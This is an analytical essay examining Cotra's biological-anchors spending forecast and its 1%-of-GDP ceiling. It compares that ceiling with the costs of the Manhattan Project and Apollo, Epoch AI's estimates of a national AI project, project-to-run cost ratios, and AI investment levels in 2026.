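In February 2026, Scott Alexander published a comparison on Astral Codex Ten in which Cotra's forecast had willingness to spend growing by a factor of 1.4 a year, while the factor was 1.7 in Epoch AI's data. He took the comparison from John Crox, who in 2025 had checked a later forecasting model by Tom Davidson against Epoch AI's measurements of AI development since 2020. Davidson's model extended Cotra's by allowing AI to speed up its own development. Alexander concluded that Cotra had been close on spending and wrong mainly on algorithmic progress.

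The 1.7 doesn't measure quite the same thing as Cotra's 1.4, because Alexander defines willingness to spend as money for chips and data centres and lists the length of training runs as a separate factor. Epoch AI estimates that training time for leading language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. In Alexander's total for computation, growth in chip spending, longer runs and cheaper computation multiply to 3.6 times a year, which leaves about 1.5 for cheaper computation.

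In Cotra's schedule, though, a longer run costs more. A company that trains for six months instead of three on the same chips uses up twice as much of their working life, or pays twice the rent. The cost of a run therefore grows by a factor of 1.7 × 1.4, or about 2.4, each year, and doubles about every nine and a half months. Crox's own figure for spending growth, about 2.5 times a year, is close to this. It covers spending on computation for companies' largest training runs and includes the effect of longer runs. The table shows the main rates on one scale.

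| Growth rate | Yearly multiple | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median, 2024–2050 | 1.09 | 8.4 years |
| Cotra's best-guess spreadsheet, from 2025 | 1.32 | 2.5 years |
| Cotra's draft, from 2025 | 1.41 | 2 years |
| Chips and data centres, Alexander's comparison | 1.7 | 1.3 years |
| Cost of a run, including longer training | 2.4 | 9.5 months |

Cotra's forecast growth rate for the cost of a training run was far below the rate Epoch AI measured. Five years of growth at 2.4 times a year multiplies spending by about 80, while five years at 1.41 times a year multiplies it by less than 6. But the two rates mostly cover different periods. Cotra's is a forecast for the years from 2025, and Epoch AI's measurements come mostly from earlier years, when she expected spending to grow slightly faster than it did.

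The evidence since 2025 on the two-year doubling time covers little more than a year and is mixed. AI companies' total spending on computation is growing much faster than that. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's compute spending was growing by 4 times a year and OpenAI's by 3 times, or doubling every six to eight months. But the cost of the largest known run has hardly changed. Grok 4 cost about $490 million in July 2025, and a year later Dror Poleg still put the record in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Growth of 2.4 times a year would have raised it to about $1.2 billion, and a two-year doubling time to about $690 million. The known record fits Cotra's slower rate better, though there may be a larger run for which outsiders have no cost estimate.

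If growth in spending on single runs really has slowed, the reason is different from the one Cotra gave. The companies could raise the money, but they spent it on other things, such as experiments and serving customers. Crox also left out this other spending when he used the cost of a run to judge what developers could afford. In a discussion of his review, he agreed that the data centres would probably cost more than his scenarios assumed, since GPT-4.5 cost $400 million to train while OpenAI's total bill for computation in 2024 was about $7 billion. A forecaster who uses growth in company budgets to predict growth in the cost of a run has to assume that the run's share of the budget stays constant.

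Crox also included a slowdown in his model, for much the same reason as Cotra. He thought the current pace could last until around 2030, when the next generation of models would need data centres costing each leading company hundreds of billions of dollars, and about as much again to serve customers. He doubted that anyone would pay so much unless AI that could do all cognitive work looked very near, so his model has growth in computation taper from 2025. Cotra had expected resistance once a run cost about $1 billion. Five years later, Crox expected it at sums more than a hundred times larger, though his figures are for building data centres and hers is for a single run.

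A limit on the length of runs may slow growth before a lack of money does. One team in the 2022 tournament argued that experiments lasting more than a few months are unwise, which would cap spending on each one. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that on current trends the leading developers will reach that length around 2027. Once run length stops growing, the cost of a run grows only as fast as spending on the chips that train it. At 1.7 times a year, the cost would double every 1.3 years, which is still faster than Cotra's forecast. Developers could speed up growth further by training on more chips at once.

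## What the Manhattan Project and Apollo suggested about the limit

Spending can't double every two years indefinitely. Starting from $1 billion in 2025, the cost of one training run would exceed American GDP in about 2057. Cotra therefore set a ceiling based on two US government projects: the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, and the Apollo programme, which landed astronauts on the Moon.

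According to Shah's summary of the draft, Cotra inferred from the Manhattan Project and Apollo that a government could spend around 0.75% of GDP a year for about four years. She raised that to 1% a year for five years because she judged that transformative AI would be worth more than either project. Dividing the total by an all-in ratio of 5 (total project spending relative to the cost of the final training run) limits that run to 1% of one year's GDP. Epoch AI traces this limit to a bullet point headed "Long-run growth" in the draft's section on willingness to spend. Shah and Hadshar name only these two projects when they describe the evidence, so the limit seems to be based on two budgets and a judgement about the value of transformative AI.

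### What the two projects cost

In 2009, some American policymakers wanted an energy effort to match the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Stine (2009) compared the projects' budgets in a Congressional Research Service report, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. She put the cost of the Manhattan Project at $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars. In its peak year, the project took 1% of federal spending and 0.4% of GDP.

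Share of GDP is a better guide than inflation-adjusted cost to what the country gave up for the Manhattan Project. The same 0.4% of GDP in 2020 would have been about $84 billion in one year. The project's inflation-adjusted cost was $22 billion, less than Google's research budget for a single year around 2020.

Stine's table dates the Manhattan Project's peak to 1946, which is probably a mistake. A project can take both 1% of federal spending and 0.4% of GDP only if the government is spending about 40% of GDP. The government spent that much during the war, but by fiscal year 1946 its share had fallen to about a quarter. The peak more likely came in 1944 or 1945, when 0.4% of GDP was roughly $0.9 billion.

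The Manhattan Project's total cost was about 1% of one year's GDP, which averaged about $210 billion during the project. That equals only two and a half years of spending at the peak rate, so spending can't have stayed near the peak for four years.

Apollo lasted longer, from the 1960 fiscal year to 1973, and cost $19.4 billion, or $98 billion in 2008 dollars. The table compares NASA's yearly budget figures with GDP from the US national accounts for the years around the peak. The Apollo column shows the programme's budget, and the NASA column shows the agency's total spending.

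| Fiscal year | Apollo | All of NASA | GDP | Apollo share | NASA share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | $0.6 billion | $2.6 billion | $638 billion | 0.10% | 0.40% |
| 1964 | $2.3 billion | $4.2 billion | $684 billion | 0.33% | 0.61% |
| 1965 | $2.6 billion | $5.1 billion | $742 billion | 0.35% | 0.69% |
| 1966 | $3.0 billion | $5.9 billion | $813 billion | 0.36% | 0.73% |
| 1967 | $2.9 billion | $5.4 billion | $860 billion | 0.34% | 0.63% |
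| 1968 | $2.6 billion | $4.7 billion | $941 billion | 0.27% | 0.50% |

Cotra's 0.75% is nearly double the peak of either project. It does match the whole of NASA in its most expensive year. The fiscal year then ran from July to June, and GDP for the twelve months to June 1966 was about $780 billion, which gives:

$5.9 billion ÷ $780 billion ≈ 0.76%

NASA's spending stayed at that level for only one year. It averaged about 0.66% from 1964 to 1967, so "0.75% for about four years" is slightly too high even for the whole agency.

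Stine gives NASA's 1966 funding as $4.5 billion, about 0.55% of GDP. The $4.5 billion appears to cover the agency's research and development appropriation but not its running costs.

Apollo's own budget arguably leaves out some of the cost of the Moon landings, because Apollo could not have reached the Moon without the Gemini flights, on which NASA practised docking in orbit under a separate budget. Stine also mentions a different NASA total for Apollo, $25.4 billion, which NASA didn't explain. If that total is right and every year's figure was too low by the same proportion, Apollo peaked at about 0.48% of GDP. NASA also ran weather satellites and planetary probes, so a fair figure for the Moon landings is between 0.4% and 0.75%, probably nearer the bottom.

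The next table compares the historical projects with the figures in Shah's summary.

| Project | Peak share of GDP | Years near the peak | Total, as a share of one year's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 0.4% | About 2 | 1% |
| Apollo | 0.4% | 4 | 2.3% |
| All of NASA, 1964–67 only | 0.76% | 4 | 2.7% |
| Cotra's reading of the precedents | 0.75% | 4 | 3% |
| Cotra's allowance for transformative AI | 1% | 5 | 5% |

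Relative to the economy, her allowance for an AI project is therefore five times the cost of the Manhattan Project and more than twice that of Apollo. If she had started from 0.4% and raised it by the same third, the yearly share would have been 0.53% and the ceiling would have been a little over half as high, a difference of slightly less than one doubling of spending.

*Biological Anchors: A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work*, Scott Alexander's February 2022 review of the draft, gave a slightly different figure for the Manhattan Project: about 0.5% of GDP at its height, or $100 billion in the 2022 economy. Alexander was considering a different part of the schedule, and asked whether a $100 billion training run in 2040 was plausible. The precedent supports that even at 0.4%, because a rich country has already spent a comparable share of its income on one technical project.

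### From 0.75% for four years to 1% for five

Cotra raised the yearly share by a third and the duration by a quarter, which increases the total by two thirds. According to Shah's summary, she did this because transformative AI would probably be more valuable than the earlier projects, both economically and strategically. A government that spent a certain share of GDP on a Moon landing should be willing to spend at least that share on something more valuable.

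The premise that transformative AI would be very valuable is hard to dispute. Cotra's definition requires the economy to double every two and a half years, which means growing by about 32% a year instead of about 3%. The extra 29% of GDP in the first year would repay a project costing 5% of GDP in about two months. Apollo had no comparable return, and the Manhattan Project's return was military.

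But this argument gives no reason to stop at 1% of GDP, because on value alone a government should be willing to spend 10% or 50%. Something other than value must limit spending, such as doubt about whether the project will succeed, competing claims on the budget, or a shortage of things to buy. Cotra's increase of a third is a judgement about how far governments would depart from past spending.

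Governments often spend far less than a calculation of value would justify. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, uses the value of roughly $10 million that American policymakers place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger from AI falls within the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it could be justified, which is far more than is actually spent on AI safety.

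Energy research is a closer comparison, because it was also a government research programme. President Jimmy Carter called the energy crisis of the 1970s the greatest challenge the country would face in his lifetime, apart from preventing war, and called the response to it "the moral equivalent of war". Federal spending on energy technology then peaked at 0.1% of GDP, a quarter of the peak for the Manhattan Project or Apollo. Over 35 years it totalled $118 billion in 2008 dollars, more than Apollo cost, but averaged only about $3 billion a year. This lower rate of spending on a goal that leaders called vital is evidence against the idea that spending rises in proportion to a project's importance.

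Some historical efforts also exceeded 1% of GDP. The NBER paper estimates that the United States in effect spent about 4% of GDP on the Covid-19 pandemic, to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. That was lost economic activity, though, which can't be redirected to computer chips. The Second World War is more relevant, since the federal government spent over 40% of GDP in a year, most of it on the war. A country that believed its survival depended on an AI model could go well past Cotra's limit, for at least a few years.

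The Manhattan Project's history makes its cost weaker evidence of what the government thought an atomic bomb was worth. The original estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, and the final cost was nearly 15 times as high. Leslie Groves, the general in charge, wrote that the Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking about the project. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a "blank check" while knowing almost nothing about what it was for. A few officials kept paying because they had started and feared that Germany would finish first, not because anyone had judged a bomb to be worth 0.4% of GDP.

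This may be encouraging for Cotra's purposes, since a secret training run could also grow past its budget. But it means that the 0.4% is what the bomb happened to require, and nobody found out how much more the government would have paid.

### State projects and company projects

Besides money, Stine compared the programmes on whether policymakers felt a threat, whether the goal was clear, and who would use the result. She concluded that the Manhattan Project and Apollo were poor models for energy policy, because energy research had several conflicting goals and private buyers would decide whether its products succeeded. In some ways, frontier AI resembles energy research more than it resembles Apollo.

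The Manhattan Project and Apollo were both responses to a foreign rival. Scientists feared a German bomb, and Congress didn't fund Apollo until 1961, after the Soviet Union had put the first human into space. Cotra's 2020 schedule assumed no such threat. If one arose, the two projects would be much better precedents, and in November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation to Congress was a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build artificial general intelligence. Without such a threat, a peacetime government would have to give a single project 1% of GDP, which was nearly 5% of federal spending just before 2020, compared with 2.2% for Apollo in its peak year.

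The Manhattan Project and Apollo also had clearer goals. Groves's engineers would know they had succeeded when a bomb exploded, and NASA would know when its astronauts came home. The test of transformative AI is an economic boom that would take years to show up, and no developer can be sure that the next run will produce it. A government that spends 1% of GDP on one run may then need to pay for another. The Manhattan Project faced some of the same doubt, and its managers produced both uranium and plutonium because they didn't know which method would work. So uncertainty doesn't rule out a large budget, but the planners in 1942 could at least describe the finished product.

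The American government was the only customer for the bomb and the lunar module, whereas AI companies sell their models to the public. Revenue lets a company fund a series of ever larger runs without persuading a legislature, but it also ties each run to the sales that investors expect from it, while a government can pay for something that earns nothing. Apollo's budget is therefore weak evidence of how much spending a company's shareholders would accept, which could be more or less.

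Hadshar objected that a company would need an enormous concentration of wealth before it could spend 1% of GDP on one project. She thought governments might make such an effort but might equally stay out. When a commenter on Cotra's draft suggested that multinational companies would draw on the world economy, Cotra replied that she had considered using a share of world output instead of national GDP. In that case she had wanted to use a lower percentage, because she expected less cooperation across the world than within something the size of a nation. She kept national GDP "because there are more reference points for it."

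In the same exchange she sketched another method, based on profit instead of the two historical cases. A forecaster could estimate the wealth a transformative model would create, guess the share its developer would keep, and work out the most a rational firm would invest. This would give enormous figures unless the forecaster allowed for the chance of failure and limits on borrowing.

Governments have powers that companies lack, and spending figures don't capture them. The Manhattan Project held a top-priority rating that let it take supplies ahead of other buyers. A modern government could also press suppliers to lower their prices. One critic of the 1% limit pointed out that Nvidia charges about $33,000 for an H100 chip and guessed that it could break even at $1,500. That guess is surely too low, because it is based on the size of the processor and ignores the expensive memory built in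 around it. Still, a government that paid close to cost would get several times as much computation for the same share of GDP.

### Whether 1% is a limit or a forecast

Cotra's two examples, the Manhattan Project and Apollo, are projects people remember because they were huge and because they worked. They show that a democracy can spend 0.4% of GDP on one technical goal, but not how often governments do this when they have an important goal. Stine's comparison includes a third programme, on energy, which even in its peak year got only a quarter of the share of GDP that the other two reached. Its best-known venture was the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which Congress created in 1980 to pay for fuel projects too risky for industry and which closed in 1986 after oil prices fell. If the list of national efforts included the disappointing ones, the average share of GDP would be much lower.

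A good reply to the complaint about selection is that Cotra wanted a ceiling, which ought to come from the largest cases. Hadshar accepted part of this reply, since she thought spending above 1% was unlikely, but her own median was lower.

The model gives spending only one value for each year, so once the schedule nears 1% of GDP, a figure chosen as the most anyone could spend becomes the forecast of what the biggest spender will pay in every later year up to 2100. Shah's complaint that the spending forecasts read like upper bounds applies most strongly here. A probability distribution with 1% near its top would have addressed it.

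In all three of the programmes that Stine studied, funding also fell soon after a rapid rise. Apollo's budget was already shrinking in 1967, two years before the first landing. Cotra's schedule stays at its ceiling for decades, and the ceiling grows with the economy. The brief historical peaks don't count heavily against this, because the schedule describes what someone would pay if a run in that year promised a transformative model. The successful run has to happen only once, and a government that had never spent 1% of GDP on AI might do so in 2060.

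There is little support for treating 1% of GDP as a maximum, since neither project ended because the country had reached the limit of what it would pay. In his 2023 study for Epoch AI, Cottier adopted 1% of GDP as an "important threshold" but said he was highly uncertain about the true limits to spending. He tested the threshold against the finances of Alphabet, whose 2021 revenue was $257.6 billion. A $200 billion run would have taken more than three quarters of that. He found it implausible that Alphabet would stake most of its revenue on one model, and concluded that the threshold was very plausible ten or more years ahead but not at the time.

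That check helps because it doesn't depend on the Manhattan Project. It is also rough, because a company pays for a training run out of profit, savings and borrowing, and its revenue has to cover its other expenses first.

### Epoch AI's "AI Manhattan Project"

In July 2025, an Epoch AI study, *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), used the same precedents to estimate the largest model that an American national project could train. It defined such a project as one in which the government starts the effort, pools privately owned chips, and spends a share of GDP similar to the peak of the Manhattan Project or Apollo. Berg and Ho assumed that the money and political support would be available, and examined whether chips or electricity would limit the project.

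Berg and Ho put the Manhattan Project's peak spending at 0.4% of GDP, or about $122 billion a year at 2025 GDP. For Apollo they used NASA's entire budget, about 0.8% of GDP, or $244 billion a year. These shares are close to Cotra's starting figures, but Berg and Ho didn't raise them to account for AI's greater value. Their larger budget totals about 2.4% of one year's GDP, spread over three years, which is half of what Cotra allowed.

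They turned the larger budget into computation as follows.

1. The project spends $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% going on hardware.
2. An H100 chip provides 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second for each dollar of its price, and later chips improve on this by 30% a year.
3. Lower-precision arithmetic doubles the speed.
4. All the chips train one model for 100 days, at 40% of their theoretical speed.

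The result is 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Berg and Ho also estimated the figure from Nvidia's sales. They projected that American buyers would spend about $230 billion a year on Nvidia's AI hardware, giving the country the equivalent of 27 million H100s by the end of 2027. They estimated that a 100-day run on those chips would use about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. With the 40% rate from their other calculation, the same chips would provide about 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is closer to their headline result of a 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run by the end of 2027.

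A run of that size, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, would use about 10,000 times the computation of GPT-4 and 500 times that of Grok 3, the largest model when they wrote. They thought it would arrive about two years ahead of the existing trend. Under Cotra's 2020 inputs, no developer reaches that size until about 2035, partly because she underestimated how much computation a dollar would buy.

The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho judged that the project could get the power, because American companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired generation in 2027, and the Defense Production Act would let the government put the project's orders first. They estimated that the power plants would cost only about $8 billion, so chips would be the tighter constraint.

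Berg and Ho studied what was physically possible and neither predicted nor recommended such a project. They noted that a national project might come about in wartime, and that a conflict over Taiwan, for example, could make it harder for Nvidia to supply the chips. The project's own demand could also push up prices. Developers need time for smaller test runs before a very large one, however much money they have, and Berg and Ho suspected that this partly explained why GPT-4.5 took longer than expected. The study doesn't test Cotra's claim about willingness to spend, because Berg and Ho assumed that willingness. Its $244 billion a year is also a budget for hardware that would last for years, so a 100-day run would use up only a small part of it.

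Berg and Ho found that the budget of their national project was in line with what private buyers would spend if Nvidia's sales stayed on trend. Pooling the chips that companies already planned to buy would give the largest project four to five times as much computation and move progress forward by about a year. The five largest American technology firms had capital spending of $380 billion in 2025, about 1.2% of GDP, though not all of it was for AI. Cotra had used wartime and Cold War projects to estimate the most a country would spend on one technology. Five years later, private companies together were spending at that rate in peacetime, though the average firm's share was only about 0.25% of GDP.

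## From a national project's budget to 1% of GDP for one run

Cotra allowed a national AI project 1% of GDP a year for five years, or 5% of one year's GDP in total. According to Shah's summary, she assumed that the whole project would cost five times as much as its final training run, which leaves a fifth of the total for the run itself. With s for the yearly share of GDP, n for the number of years and r for the all-in ratio:

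ceiling = s × n ÷ r = 1% × 5 ÷ 5 = 1%

The calculation begins and ends with 1% of GDP only because the project lasts five years and costs five times as much as its final run. The first 1% is what the whole project spends each year, while the second is the total cost of one run, however long it lasts. At the 2020 American GDP of about $21 trillion, such a project would spend $210 billion a year and $1.05 trillion in total, and its final run would cost $210 billion. The ceiling for a six-month run would also be $210 billion, not half that.

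Cotra's template spreadsheet has one cell for the ceiling, set to 1%. It has no cells for the project's length or the ratio, so a reader who disagrees with either has to redo the division by hand.

### Other ratios and other project totals

Shah and Hadshar report different totals for the projects. Shah's summary gives 0.75% of GDP for about four years, or 3%, which Cotra then raised to 5%. Hadshar quotes page 5 of the draft, which gives about 1.7% of a year's GDP for the Manhattan Project over five years and about 3.6% for Apollo over its four peak years. Both of these totals are well above the sums of the projects' budgets, 1% and 2.3% respectively.

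The table divides each total by three ratios from the range that Cotra thought plausible.

| Project total, as a share of one year's GDP | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 5 | Ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, Cotra's allowance for transformative AI | 2.5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 3.6%, the draft's figure for Apollo | 1.8% | 0.72% | 0.36% |
| 3%, the unadjusted total in Shah's summary | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 1.7%, the draft's figure for the Manhattan Project | 0.85% | 0.34% | 0.17% |

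The highest ceiling in the table is about 15 times the lowest. The ratio varies by a factor of five and the project total by a factor of three, so the ceiling depends more on how an AI developer divides its money than on what the United States paid for the atomic bomb or the Moon landings.

In the page 5 passage, Cotra moves from the two historical totals to "~1%" without mentioning a ratio or an increase for the value of AI. The midpoint of her two totals is 2.65%, so a ratio of about 2.7, which is within her range but near the bottom, would give 1% without any increase. She may have chosen 1% as a sensible round number that several lines of reasoning support, in which case the steps in Shah's summary are one justification among others.

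Cotra also used this range of ratios to get from a project costing hundreds of billions of dollars to a $100 billion run in 2040, so a ratio that is too low would make both the middle and the top of the schedule too high.

### Why Cotra expected the ratio to fall

Cotra's ratio of project cost to run cost was 10 to 100 for 2020, so AlphaStar's run of about $1 million implies a project of $10 million to $100 million. She expected the ratio to fall to between 2 and 10 "in the medium term", because developers would have much more reason to reduce it once runs became expensive. A ratio of 5 is about the middle of that range.

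Part of the fall is almost automatic, because a laboratory needs a team of researchers whether its final run costs $1 million or $1 billion, and the wage bill grows much more slowly than the cost of the run. If a national project employed 5,000 people for five years at $1 million a year each, they would cost $25 billion, only about 2% of a $1.05 trillion budget.

Experiments, by contrast, have to grow with the final run to be informative. A developer planning a very large run first trains smaller models to check that the method still works. If each test run is half the size of the next, the tests together cost about as much as the final run, so the ratio of total cost to final-run cost is already about 2 before counting salaries, data or failed attempts. A project about to spend 1% of GDP on a single run would have good reason to test more, to avoid discovering a mistake halfway through.

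### Evidence on the ratio since 2020

Epoch AI estimated what it cost to develop leading models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, including experiments and staff. Hardware took 47–67% of the total, research staff 29–49%, and energy the remaining 2–6%. The final run can't have cost more than what remained after paying research staff, so the total was at least 1.4 to 2 times the cost of the final run. Hardware costs also cover experiments, and if those used as much computation as the final run, the total was 2.8 to 3.9 times its cost.

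The ratio is higher if the project has to pay for all of the chips, not just for the time the final run uses them. *Report on frontier model training* estimates that renting the hardware for GPT-4's final run cost about $60 million, assuming the developer got the low price that comes with a long rental commitment. Buying the same hardware would have cost roughly $500 million, about eight times as much. The $500 million is arguably a better measure of what a developer must invest to produce such a model, since a cluster of that size has to exist before the run can start. It overstates the cost of the model, though, because the chips can later train others.

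OpenAI's $3 billion of training computation in 2024 was also about eight times the cost of the GPT-4.5 training run. Including computation for other models makes this ratio too high for GPT-4.5, while leaving out salaries makes it too low. OpenAI's total computing bill for the year was more than 17 times the cost of the run, but that bill includes answering users' questions, which isn't part of developing a model.

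These estimates range from about 3 to about 8, so Cotra's ratio of 5 looks reasonable for the models of 2022 to 2024. A ratio of 7.5 would lower the ceiling from 1% of GDP to 0.67%.

Her expectation that the ratio would fall as runs grew more expensive has less support. OpenAI's bill for cloud computing reached about $16 billion in 2025, according to media reports cited in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That is more than double its 2024 bill and over 30 times the cost of the year's largest known run, xAI's Grok 4. The comparison mixes two companies, and an unknown part of the growth came from serving customers. Still, a falling ratio would normally mean that the largest run takes a growing share of the computing budget, and there is no public evidence that this share grew.

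Companies may not have the incentive to limit spending on experiments that Cotra had in mind. She was thinking of a project whose purpose is to produce one model, where money spent on experiments leaves less for the final run. OpenAI trains many models and can use what it learns from an experiment in all of them, so it has no particular reason to keep its spending on experiments to a small multiple of the cost of any single run. A government project with one goal would be closer to Cotra's case.

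If a project spends its whole budget on chips at the outset and the chips last four years, a ratio of 5 implies that the final run uses a fifth of their life, or about nine and a half months. That is slightly longer than the roughly nine months that Epoch AI considers the longest run that makes economic sense. A 100-day run would use only about 7% of the chips' life, which would raise the ratio to nearly 15 and lower the ceiling to about 0.34% of GDP. The project could raise that ceiling by selling the chips afterwards or renting them out between experiments, since others would then pay for part of their life. But a 100-day run at the full 1% of GDP would require the project to have chips available worth about 15% of a year's GDP, three times its entire budget.

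### National GDP or world output

Cotra tied the ceiling to the largest national economy, which she assumed would grow 3% a year, roughly the American average over the previous few decades. The commenter who preferred world output thought it would raise the ceiling by two or three doublings, or another four to six years of spending growth at a two-year doubling time.

Two doublings is the better estimate because world output in 2020 was about four times US GDP. A ceiling of 1% of world output would have been about $840 billion for one run instead of $210 billion. The commenter also considered a world split into blocs, with Alphabet dominant everywhere except China and Baidu dominant there, and still expected roughly a fourfold increase.

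The same commenter argued that a company like Alphabet doesn't have to pay for pensions or an army, so it could put a much larger fraction of its resources into one project than a government could. But it has far fewer resources than a whole economy, because governments and households use so much of that economy for other things. The commenter guessed that the two effects would roughly offset each other and leave about 1% of total GDP for very large projects.

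Cotra would have used a lower percentage for world output because she expected coordination to be "thinner" across the world than within a group the size of a nation, whether or not that group was literally a nation. Her GDP figure is therefore a rough measure of how large a group of people and institutions can act together, and she need not assume that a government will pay.

The two versions give the same ceiling only if the share of world output is about 0.25%. Cotra didn't say how far she would have lowered the percentage, and she told the commenter that she felt "pretty uncertain" about the question. International projects offer some evidence that the share should be low. Hadshar quotes a team in the 2022 forecasting tournament that compared a possible international AI project to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, and to ITER, an experimental fusion reactor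 in France. Neither has cost anywhere near 0.25% of a year's world output, a share that came to about $210 billion in 2020. However, nobody expected a collider to make money, so the comparison is weak evidence of what multinational companies would pay for a profitable technology.

Cotra mentioned one practical advantage of using national GDP, its "reference points". Historians and budget offices have measured the Manhattan Project and Apollo against American GDP, and there is no comparable list of global projects. The world economy has grown at a broadly similar pace to the American one, so the choice between national and world GDP affects how high the ceiling is far more than how fast it rises.

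### What a rational firm would invest

Cotra's alternative method, which starts from profit, needs three estimates: the worldwide gain from a transformative model, the share of that gain its developer would keep, and the size of the leading company over time. She thought the gain would be easy to calculate from her definition of transformative AI. She gave no numbers for the other two.

The method is simple to try. The extra growth that her definition requires, 29% of world output in the first year, is about 116% of American GDP. If p is the chance that the project succeeds and k is the share of the gain that the developer keeps, then the most it should pay for the whole project, counting only the first year's gain, is:

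p × k × 116% of American GDP

A developer with an even chance of success that expected to keep a tenth of the gain would spend up to 5.8% of GDP, close to the 5% that Cotra allowed. But one with a 10% chance of success and a 1% share would stop at about 0.1% of GDP, while one with an 80% chance and a 30% share would go to 28%. Competition could easily push the share down to 1%, because rivals who train similar models force prices down and most of the gain then goes to customers. Nobody in 2020 had a good way to choose between these cases. The method replaces a judgement about whether an AI project resembles Apollo with judgements about the chance of success and the share of the gain, which are at least as hard to make, although it states them openly.

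The size of the leading company matters because a firm can invest only what it can raise, however attractive the project. Cotra suggested tying the company's size to either the growth of the world economy or the profits from smaller models. In 2020 there were hardly any such profits to measure. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Revenue isn't profit, but a forecaster who used the second approach today would project the leading company to grow far faster than the economy.

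How far that growth can go depends on the supply of chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15–20% of the world's working AI computing power. In a deliberately naive illustration, Epoch AI supposed that they start from 20% and grow a third faster than the world total each year, reaching about 80% within five years. If AI investment stayed at its 2026 level of about 3% of American GDP and the two companies split that 80% evenly, each would use computing worth about 1.2% of GDP a year. Over five years, that comes to more than Cotra's whole project budget. A company could then pay for a project on the scale of her national one out of its ordinary business, though it would also need the same chips to serve customers. Epoch AI doesn't expect the fast growth to last that long unless chip production also speeds up, which it thinks would require AI to speed up the whole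 economy.

The commenter who expected altruism to push spending above the rational amount gave the example of Microsoft, some of whose earnings have gone to global development because one of its owners gave his fortune away. An altruistically funded project wouldn't need to pay back on schedule. Cotra still thought it more likely that a shortage of capital would keep spending below the rational amount.

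Her answer fits the arithmetic better for runs as large as the ceiling. Where the rational amount is 6% or 28% of GDP, no company can reach it, so the limit on borrowing determines how much it spends. Donations could matter for a $1 billion run, but a $210 billion run would use up all but the largest private fortunes. The large cloud companies already seem to be nearing a financial limit. Epoch AI finds that their capital spending now takes up most of their operating profits, so a much faster expansion would require borrowing or new investors.

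### Hobbhahn's objections

In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn published a revised version of the model with a post called *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*. None of its ten points concerns spending or the 1% ceiling. Most are about the compute requirement and how fast it falls. He thought human brains learn inefficiently compared with neural networks, which would make Cotra's anchors too high. He also thought she had underestimated algorithmic progress and ignored the help AI would give to AI research, and that the evolution and genome anchors deserved much less weight. His only argument for longer timelines was that hardware would improve more slowly than Cotra assumed, and he later decided he had probably been wrong about that.

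Hobbhahn's changes moved the median year in which a transformative model becomes affordable from about 2052 to about 2036. He tried to change as few inputs as possible, so his silence on spending is only weak evidence that he agreed with Cotra's projection. Someone who expects transformative AI around 2036 also has little reason to dispute the spending ceiling of 1% of frontier GDP, because Cotra's schedule reaches about $45 billion that year, when the ceiling would be about $340 billion.

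He listed government intervention, international conflict and financial crises among the things he had left out, and expected each to delay his dates a little. Each could also change how much a developer can spend. Conflict is the clearest case, because it could persuade a government to pay for a national project, which would bring the date forward.

### AI investment in 2026

The commenter who objected to Nvidia's chip prices also asked whether the 1% described what the industry was already spending across many separate efforts. It doesn't. Cotra's ceiling of 1% of American GDP, about $330 billion, applies to a single run. According to Epoch AI, worldwide capital spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 3% of American GDP and almost 1% of world output. That is three times the ceiling, but it combines the spending of many companies on equipment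 that will outlast any single run. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computation in 2026, about 0.15% of American GDP, to cover its research and its users as well as its training runs. A run at Cotra's ceiling would cost more than six times that entire budget, and more than 600 times what Grok 4 cost.

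## When the schedule reaches its ceiling

The year in which spending stops growing faster than GDP follows from Cotra's starting level, doubling time, ceiling and GDP growth rate. In the passages that Hadshar quotes, Cotra expects spending to keep pace with GDP "eventually" but names no year. The only later value she gives there is $100 billion in 2040, roughly a quarter of that year's ceiling of about $380 billion.

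Cottier read the draft as reaching the limit sooner, writing in his 2023 study for Epoch AI that the initial growth rate dominates until around 2035, when the limits of GDP growth take over. He may have meant the year in which the curve visibly starts to bend, since spending can't reach 1% of GDP by then on the draft's schedule. Doubling every two years brings it to $32 billion in 2035, about a tenth of the ceiling. Reaching the ceiling that year would require doubling every 14 months.

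### A reconstruction with a sharp corner

The simplest way to combine the parts is to let spending double at a constant rate until it hits the ceiling and then follow the ceiling exactly. The dates below are a reconstruction from Cotra's inputs, not figures from her draft. At 3% growth from $21 trillion in 2020, American GDP in 2025 is $24.3 trillion in 2020 dollars, which makes the ceiling $243 billion. With t for the years after 2025 and d for the doubling time, spending in billions of dollars is whichever is smaller:

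2^(t/d), or 243 × 1.03^t

Setting the two equal gives the number of years until they meet:

t = ln 243 ÷ (ln 2 ÷ d − ln 1.03)

| Doubling time | Spending meets the ceiling in | Spending in that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years, the draft and the template | 2042 | $406 billion |
| 2.26 years, exactly $100 billion in 2040 | 2044 | $437 billion |
| 2.5 years, the best-guess spreadsheet | 2047 | $469 billion |

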